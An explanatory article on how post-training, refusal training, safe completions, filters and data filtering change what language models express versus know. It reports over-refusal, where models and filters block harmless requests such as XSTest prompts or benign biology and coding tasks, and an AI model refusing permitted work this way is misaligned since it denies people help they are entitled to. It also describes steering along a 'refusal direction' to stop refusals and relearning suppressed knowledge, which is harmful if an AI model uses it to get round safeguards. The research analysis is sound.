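Laubrock's second task gave the opposite result. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training, but several base models answered badly. The table gives d′, which cannot exceed 4.54 in this test.

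| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18% to 25%, so their results are less certain than those for OLMo 2 and Apertus. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and applied it to negated ones. In both base models, it ranked the false negated statements above the true ones. This suggests that the base models answered according to whether the city and country belong together and ignored the word "not". Post-training made the models take "not" into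 account.

A third set of statements covered a variety of facts, without negation. Post-training changed these answers little in most of the models, and the probe results suggest that there was little left to express. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe reached 2.15 and the answers 1.79, so the answers already expressed most of what the probe could detect. Comparing a probe with the answers can therefore help distinguish missing knowledge from unexpressed knowledge. If the probe succeeds where the answers fail, the model has the information but does not express it. If both do poorly, the model probably lacks the information, though it may hold it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read, or need a different prompt to retrieve it.

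### Swapping layers and states between models

A probe only observes a model, so researchers must change something inside the model to find out what determines its answer. Laubrock used two techniques to do this. *Model stitching* joins the first layers of one version of a model to the remaining layers of another. Stitching works without further adjustment if both versions come from the same pretrained weights. *Activation patching* runs one version on a prompt, records its internal states at chosen tokens in one layer, and inserts them into the other version as it processes the same prompt.

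The table shows results for Apertus, a 32-layer model, on the textbook summaries. The post-trained version is the one after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where the decline occurred.

| Combination | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Post-trained model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers post-trained, the rest base | −0.50 |
| First 8 layers base, the rest post-trained | 0.59 |
| Base, with post-trained states for the text (layer 16) | 0.43 |
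| Base, with post-trained states after the text (layer 16) | −0.42 |
| Post-trained, with base states for the text (layer 16) | −0.11 |
| Post-trained, with base states after the text (layer 16) | 0.41 |

Post-training changed more than the final step from internal state to word. If it had changed only that step, the result would depend on the upper layers, but eight early layers from the post-trained model were enough to abolish the base model's sensitivity, even with the other 24 layers taken from the base model. Halfway through the network, swapping the internal states at the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred the whole effect, while swapping the states at the text made almost no difference.

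A change in expression can begin this early because of how information moves through the network. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. At every layer, this token and the tokens of the question collect information from the text, and what they collect depends on their own states in the layers below. If training alters those states in the early layers, the later layers receive different features of the same text and process them with unchanged weights. A probe can still read the text as easily as before, but the answer now depends on different features.

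A small change can reverse a model's judgements. Suppose one number in the internal state is higher for AI texts, and the base model's "AI" score is 0.2 times that number. If training changes the factor to −0.2, a probe of the internal state works exactly as well as before, but the model now reverses the order of every pair of texts it used to rank correctly.

Post-training also changed how much weight the models gave to other information in the prompt. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising this from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16. It multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4 in the base models, and by between about 40 and 56,000 in five of the six post-trained models. The increase was larger after post-training partly because post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general, but it would still make a large difference to anyone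 who used the probabilities.

These results support a modified version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Most of what the models represented about the texts survived post-training, but the changes were not limited to the final layers or to format, and sometimes affected how the models represented the input. For the negated statements, inserting the post-trained OLMo 2's states for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so OLMo 2 had learned to represent the statement itself differently.

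Both techniques create combinations that were never trained, and these can behave unlike their parts. The first hybrid in the table did worse than either of the models it was built from. Laubrock found no such problem when stitching the same models on the statements about various facts, but the models judged those statements well above chance, where small disturbances matter less. Patching also can't identify which computation produced a difference. The states after the text contain everything they have collected in the layers below, so a successful swap shows only where the difference is at that layer.

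### The relearning test

Another way to test whether a model has lost an ability is to try to restore it with brief training on related material. If the model recovers the ability much faster than the same training teaches it to a model that never had it, the ability was probably suppressed rather than erased.

Suppose a developer trains the homework helper to forget 1,000 facts, and it then answers only 5% of questions about them correctly. The developer retrains it on 500 of the facts and tests it on the other 500, because retraining would restore the first 500 whether or not the weights still held them. If the score on the other 500 rises to 70%, and those facts can't be inferred from the first 500, the weights must still have held many of them. To check how much of the gain comes from better guessing and practice with the format, the developer gives the same retraining to a comparable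 model that never learned any of the facts. If that model's score rises to only 8%, guessing and practice account for little of the recovery.

Skills are harder to test because they don't divide into separate facts. The evaluator has to compare how much training the tested model and a control model need to perform the skill, and the result depends on the choice of control. A Spanish speaker who has never known Portuguese still learns it faster than someone who speaks only English. The control model should therefore match the tested model in everything except the lost ability.

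Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same adaptation methods to the pretrained Olmo 3 7B and, as an extreme control, to a copy with random weights. The best GSM8K score was 67.6% for the pretrained model and 1.1% for the random one, so the adaptation clearly relied on what pretraining had supplied. But the random model lacked language as well as arithmetic, and the pretrained model had never lost anything, so the comparison cannot show whether an intervention suppressed or erased a skill.

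Laubrock came closer by training the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. On new news texts, d′ was −0.30 without the judgements, 0.13 when their labels were random, and 4.28 when the labels were correct. With correct labels, d′ also rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries.

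The model may have improved this quickly because it already had the ability. But the task may also be easy to learn, since a classifier that uses only word frequencies can also learn to separate such texts from a few examples.

The chat messages provide better evidence. The same training made the model's answers about them worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58. The features that distinguish AI from human news do not distinguish AI from human chats in the same way. When Laubrock took a probe that had learned to recognise AI news from the base model's states and applied it to the chats, it made mistakes similar to the trained model's. Its scores correlated with the trained model's answers at 0.68, compared with 0.32 for a word-frequency classifier. The training therefore seems to have connected the answer to features that the base model already computed. Testing only on news would not have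 shown that this connection was wrong for chats.

Neither experiment started with a model that had lost an ability through an intervention, which a full relearning test requires. Such a test is more convincing when the ability returns than when it does not, because slow relearning could mean that the information is gone, but also that the learning rate was too low, the training examples were unsuitable, or the intervention had made the model harder to train. A developer who says that a model has permanently lost some dangerous knowledge should therefore try several kinds of retraining and report how much of each the model withstood without regaining the knowledge.

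## What refusal policies withhold and what they remove

Companies don't want their language models to help with some tasks, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. When a system declines such a request, the user can't tell why from the lack of an answer alone. The model may have learned the answer but withheld it, a filter may have stopped the request before the model ran, or the model may never have learned the answer. The difference matters if the safeguard fails, because the model can then give the answer only if it has learned it.

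### Four ways to stop an answer

Suppose a student asks the homework helper how thieves steal cars. The developer may have used *refusal training*, a form of post-training that uses examples or rewards to teach the model to decline such questions. Post-training can also teach a model to give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest, which OpenAI calls *safe completion*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy under which OpenAI's models may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but no instructions.

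A filter around the model can block a question about car theft, block the reply, or pass the question to a different model. The developer can also leave texts about car theft out of the training data.

| Method | Changes the weights | Model knows the answer | What the student gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | A refusal |
| Safe completion | Yes | Yes | General information without the risky detail |
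| Filter | No | Yes | A block, or another model's reply |
| Material left out of training | Yes | No | A wrong answer or "I don't know" |

An evaluator can check these predictions. Removing a filter should restore the model's unfiltered answers. After refusal training or safe-completion training, probes and the relearning test should still detect the knowledge. If the developer left the material out of the training data, the relearning test should detect little, but the model should still be able to use a document that supplies the answer.

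### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

OpenAI used refusal training for its model o3 and safe completions for GPT-5. To explain the change, Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 answered one in full and refused the other because it responded to the intent each request's wording suggested. Safe-completion training is instead based on what the reply contains.

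The model first learns from example replies of three kinds. It answers harmless questions in full, gives general guidance where the policy restricts the details, and otherwise refuses with a brief reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two other models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness ($h$) and one for safety ($s$), and the reward is their product:

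$$r = h \cdot s$$

The table applies this formula to invented scores for a question whose full answer would break the policy.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The reward depends only on the reply, so a model gains nothing by forgetting the instructions. It only has to leave them out.

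Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, to isolate the effect of the training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the replies. Safe completions made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. The researchers scored helpfulness only for safe replies, and safe completions raised it by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts.

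Much of that rise may come from better refusals. The scale gives 1 point to a bare refusal, 2 to one that adds safety advice, and 3 to a reply with concrete, suitable alternatives. A model can gain two points without supplying any of what the user asked for. The alternatives may be valuable to someone with a legitimate purpose, but the score does not measure how much of the original answer the model withholds.

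People also compared the two models' replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time, and its share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower. The gains were larger between o3 and GPT-5, but those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

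The safe-completion models' failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because these percentages cover only unsafe replies, a model could lower its percentage by producing more mild failures. The human ratings cover all replies, so they are better evidence that serious failures became rarer.

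### The same weights with and without a filter

Comparing Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos comes close to a direct test of a filter. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the safeguards are still the only difference between them in version 5.2. In the previous version, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

That 5.1-point gap measures lost performance on harmless work, not how much dangerous knowledge the filter withholds. As paddo points out, the benchmark's tasks include physics simulations, computer-aided design and formal proofs, but no cybersecurity. The filter seems to have misclassified some of these tasks as attacks and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. According to Anthropic's footnote to the scores, the test used earlier, less precise safeguards, so the loss may be smaller in the released product.

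The size of such a gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Let $f$ be the share of tasks on which the filter intervenes, $m$ the unfiltered model's success rate on those tasks, and $b$ the success rate of whatever replaces it. The filter then lowers the total score by

$$f\,(m-b)$$

If the filter intervened on 10% of the tasks, for example, a gap of 5.1 points would mean that Mythos scored 51 points higher than the replacement on those tasks. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic gave Fable a zero whenever the safeguards intervened, so $b$ was 0. A benchmark of only forbidden tasks could show a gap of almost 100 points with the same model and the same filter.

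Outside testers had trouble with this arrangement in the first version of Fable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The system did this with every task on one benchmark, ProgramBench. A tester who didn't know about the substitution would have published Opus 4.8's score under Fable's name.

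The model still has its dangerous abilities when a filter blocks access to them. In its system card for version 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company decided to restrict access to this ability with safeguards, while allowing vetted organisations to use Mythos for legitimate research.

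Mythos still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, because post-training taught it to. Comparing Fable with Mythos therefore measures only the difference in safeguards around the model. Measuring the effect of refusal training would require comparing Mythos with a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic makes for testing and which has no safeguards at all. However, that version has different weights from Mythos.

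A filter can also replace a refusal with an answer. According to the system card, as quoted by paddo, Fable with its fallback models was slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. An evaluator counting refusals for the whole system therefore cannot assume that a filter only adds to the model's refusals.

### Leaving material out of training

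The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the Chinese company Moonshot had instead removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

Kimi's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do most of the tasks. One likely reason is that attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. A model that learns how programs handle memory, passwords and network traffic has learned much of what an attacker needs, even if its training data contains no descriptions of attacks. Removing such descriptions takes away some tricks and examples but leaves the general skill.

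Kimi's loss of 9.5 points and Fable's of 5.1 are not comparable, because Kimi lost points on the kind of task Moonshot wanted it to do worse at, while Fable lost points on tasks Anthropic did not want to block. Anthropic can restore the lost performance by relaxing a filter, as it does for users of Mythos. Moonshot has no filter to relax, so it would have to train Kimi further on the missing material.

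Moonshot also publishes Kimi's weights, so whoever downloads and runs them decides which filters to put around the model. A developer who wants a safeguard to stay with the model therefore has to build it into the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering texts on topics related to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

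The filtered models resisted relearning the excluded knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards had withstood. If filtering had only trained the models to withhold the knowledge, they should have recovered it much sooner. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can keep a model from having certain knowledge, rather than only keep it from revealing that knowledge in its answers.

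However, the filtered models could still read, combine and apply dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A system that gives such a model access to documents therefore needs other safeguards as well.

Filtering appears to have worked better in *Deep Ignorance* than for Kimi, perhaps because facts are easier to leave out than skills. A specific fact about a pathogen may appear in relatively few documents, while the skills behind a cyberattack appear throughout ordinary programming texts. But the two cases also differ in model size, subject and test. A much larger model might infer some of the missing biology from what remains, and we can't tell from the two hacking scores how Kimi would do in a relearning test.

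### What a model knows when it refuses

Most safety training is meant to change what a model says, and developers seldom check how it affects what the model knows. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models to answer 864 survey questions about values and politics on behalf of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, then compared the answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index.

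They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their topics, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. Models with full post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, such as how important family is in one's life.

To score an answer, Zahraei and colleagues measured its distance from the average human answer in that country, as a share of the scale:

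$$\text{score} = 1-\frac{|\text{model's answer}-\text{human average}|}{\text{length of scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 4, for example, the model might answer 3 where people averaged 1.8. Its score is then 1 − 1.2/3, or 0.6.

The open model OLMo 3 32B is useful here because its developers published versions from several stages of post-training. The table shows how it handled the sensitive questions.

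| Stage of post-training | Refused | Score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference optimisation | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

After the training, the model refused nearly four times as often, but the answers it still gave were no less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues compare the training to an output filter that leaves the model's knowledge undamaged.

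Refusing the hardest questions would raise the average score of the rest, but that alone cannot explain the rise in the first step. Even if the newly refused questions had all scored zero, dropping them would have raised the average only to 0.667. The prompts may matter too, since the paper also gives 35.7% as the refusal rate for prompts that tell the model to imagine being from a certain country. The figures may therefore not describe the model's behaviour in general.

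The scores cover only the questions the model answered, so they cannot show whether training erased what the model knew about the questions it refused. To find out, Zahraei and colleagues needed a way to see what the model would have said if it had not refused.

For each refusal, Zahraei and colleagues applied the first-token method used in opinion surveys, which has the same weaknesses here, and averaged the answer options, weighted by their probabilities. Across all the models, these hidden answers to sensitive questions scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models with safety training. The researchers call this the *alignment veto*, because the model seems to form an accurate answer that safety training then blocks.

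The gap of 0.028 is small, and the two scores come from different questions. The models refused most often on questions about LGBTQ+ topics, where they were reasonably accurate when they answered. They readily answered questions about gender equality, but their answers were poor. This difference between topics could produce the gap by itself.

Suppose a model's answers score 0.75 on one topic and 0.65 on another, whether it gives them or withholds them by refusing. It refuses 60% of the questions on the first topic and 20% on the second. If each topic has the same number of questions, the withheld answers average about 0.73 and the given answers about 0.68, even though refusing doesn't affect accuracy on either topic. It would be fairer to compare answers to the same question between runs where the model answered and runs where it refused, but most of the sensitive questions didn't have both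 kinds of run.

The scoring method may also favour the hidden answers. If a model gives equal probability to options 1 and 3 on a four-point scale, and people average 2, its hidden answer is 2 and gets a perfect score. Picking either option would score only 0.67. Against this explanation, Zahraei and colleagues found no gap on the 788 moderately sensitive questions, and the hidden answers matched the full spread of human answers better than the given answers did.

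The readings for single questions are also unstable. They changed when Zahraei and colleagues reversed or renamed the option labels, so the researchers use them only as averages over many questions. But there are only 29 sensitive questions to average over. The paper gives two p-values for the gap, one below one in ten trillion and one of 0.025. The first may treat thousands of replies to the same few questions as independent evidence, in which case the second is more reliable.

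Zahraei and colleagues had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity, to check that their choice of questions had not produced the result. The top quarter contained 222 questions, including all of the original 29. On this wider set, the gap in average scores disappeared, although in most of the models the hidden answers to the added questions still matched the spread of human opinion better. The researchers conclude that the veto covers only the narrow topics that safety training targets. That is possible, but the gap would also disappear on a wider set if it depended on the particular mix of 29 questions.

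The claim that refusal hides some of a model's knowledge requires only that the hidden answers be about as good as the given ones. Their score must still be compared with a baseline, because a model with no relevant knowledge that spread its probability evenly would land in the middle of the scale. Where people average 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, the midpoint scores 0.77. The hidden answers' score of 0.718 is convincing evidence of knowledge only if it is higher than the midpoint's score on the same questions.

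According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, the idea that safety training changes outputs more than internal representations is a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation. The results from OLMo and the other models fit this view. They make suppression likely for some questions but do not show how much knowledge survives in general.

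### How a model computes a refusal

Researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism that produces refusals. One can picture a model's internal state at a given layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The average state for harmful prompts lies some distance from the average state for harmless ones, and the arrow from one to the other is called the *refusal direction*:

$$\mathbf{r} = \text{mean state (harmful prompts)} - \text{mean state (harmless prompts)}$$

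Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that this single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. Changing a model's states along it can make the model refuse harmless requests or stop it from refusing. Zahraei and colleagues got the same result with their survey questions, where the refusal rate moved from 0% to 100% as they varied the strength of the direction. When the model no longer refused, it gave the answer its probabilities had indicated. This is better evidence for suppression than the scores, because it shows that the model could give the hidden answer.

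A separate experiment used questions that a model answered for one country but refused for another. Copying internal states from the answered version into the refused one changed the decision in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying in the other direction changed it in 7. The experiment covered only eight of the sensitive questions and one model.

Recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it appear to be separate steps. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that shows models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and work by Wu and colleagues that divides refusal into recognition and execution. A model might therefore recognise a request as harmful and answer anyway, or refuse one it does not represent as harmful. Further training could change whether it refuses without changing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless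 ones.

A model may also refuse because it does not know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set about finding a phone number, for instance, one prompt might name an invented person and another a real private individual. The other two prompts were similar questions that the model should answer. The researchers calculated one direction for each kind of refusal.

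The two directions were similar but not identical. Their peak cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models tested, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the average of the two. This adds no new evidence, because any two directions with a cosine similarity of $c$ each have a component of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ along their average.

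They then trained probes to recognise one kind of refusal and tested them on the other.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on the same kind | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on safety grounds | 82–86% | 81–86% |
| Refusals from ignorance | 95–96% | 58–63% |

In a test where guessing would score 50%, a probe trained on safety refusals recognised refusals from ignorance about as well as it recognised safety refusals. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance did not carry over to safety refusals as well. Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism shared by both kinds first triggers the refusal, and later layers determine the specific grounds.

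The choice of prompts may have contributed to the overlap. Because the researchers wanted the prompts to match, many of the questions that the models could not answer were on sensitive topics, such as personal data or cybersecurity. A model could refuse a request for an invented person's phone number both to protect privacy and because it lacks the information. The safety probe would then detect these refusals because they were partly safety refusals. Asking about invented rivers or novels would help to separate the two reasons for refusing.

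Because of the overlap, an evaluator may not be able to tell from a probe for "refusal" why a model refuses, so supplying the answer in a document remains the simpler test.

The refusal mechanism also depends on how developers train the model. Nguyen and colleagues taught three pretrained models to refuse, each in three ways. One method had the model imitate example replies, another added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third, preference optimisation, used pairs of better and worse replies. In all three models, the refusal directions from imitation and preference optimisation resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In two of the models, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after training without reasoning, but grew gradually stronger through the network after training with it.

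A feature found in one model may be absent from another. Zahraei and colleagues found a component of Tulu 3 8B's internal states that was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions and none of the benign ones. The corresponding components in OLMo and Llama were barely better than noise. Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal can also depend mainly on the opening tokens of a reply. A finding about how one model refuses is therefore weak evidence about how another does, even if both refuse the same requests.

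### The cost to harmless users

A refusal policy based on recognising suspicious requests will also block some harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They also tested harmful requests, some of them disguised. The first figure in each pair is the share of harmless prompts refused, and the second is the share of harmful requests answered.

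| Model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% / 65.5% | 59.6% / 34.3% | 42.8% / 6.7% | 34.4% / 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% / 72.1% | 36.0% / 31.0% | 0.8% / 7.9% | 31.6% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% / 33.3% | 62.4% / 7.4% | 24.0% / 4.3% | 32.0% / 3.8% |

All three methods reduced harmful answers, but in every model imitation left the most harmful answers and the most refusals of harmless prompts. Over-refusal is therefore not just an unavoidable result of making a model safer. With reasoning added, Gemma refused almost no harmless prompts and still answered far fewer harmful ones than after plain imitation.

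Preference optimisation is harder to judge because it used different training data. The other two methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety-related ones, while preference optimisation used 11,179 prompts, all from a safety dataset. The count of refused harmless prompts also relied on matching replies to a list of typical refusal phrases. This can misclassify replies that open in an unusual way, and models trained to write out their reasoning may write such openings more often.

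Filters can cause over-refusal even if the model itself does not. According to Anthropic's system card for version 5, Mythos and Fable very rarely refused benign prompts on sensitive topics such as those in the company's usage policy. Yet the filters wrongly blocked Fable 5 users often enough that Anthropic adjusted them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. According to paddo, Anthropic also reduced false alarms in cybersecurity by 60% with version 5.1.

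If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose that 100 in every million requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 101 harmless for each harmful one. Cutting false alarms by 60% reduces this to about 40. The harmless requests that look most suspicious often come from people who need the answer for their work, such as biologists and security engineers.

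Over-refusal may also affect some groups more than others. In the survey by Zahraei and colleagues, the models described opinion on sensitive topics most accurately for Palestine, but they also refused questions about Palestine most often, 35.2% of the time. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the sensitive questions and had almost no extra refusals, so a model does not have to refuse these questions to meet its developer's safety standards.

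Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should report such opinions at all. A developer might decide that a model should not voice widespread hostility to a minority as its own view, but still want it to report accurately what a survey found. A policy that blocks both withholds information without a clear reason.

### The case for refusing when the knowledge remains

A refusal leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Removing that knowledge would often prevent good uses too. An engineer has to understand how attacks work to defend against them, and a researcher developing a vaccine has to understand the disease. A model without the knowledge can't help these people, even if a vetting programme approves them. Anthropic can offer Mythos to approved organisations only because the model still has the ability.

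A developer can also correct a filter quickly. Anthropic changed what Fable 5 would answer in biology by adjusting safeguards around the model. A developer that removed too much material from the training data has to train the model again, and if it removed too little, the model already has the knowledge.

Imperfect refusal can still prevent harm. Many people who ask for something dangerous will give up when refused, and those who persist lose time and may attract the provider's attention. OpenAI's policy also requires the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, even if it would give the same general information to anyone else. This refusal is meant to keep the model from taking part in a crime, which removing knowledge could not achieve, because the model is allowed to share the information with other users.

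These arguments are strongest when the developer runs the system and can monitor its use, update its filters and decide who gets access. They are much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because a mistake is permanent and the developer cannot see how people use the model. The developer of such a model has good reason to leave the most dangerous material out of training, even at the loss of some legitimate uses, as long as it tests what the model can still do.
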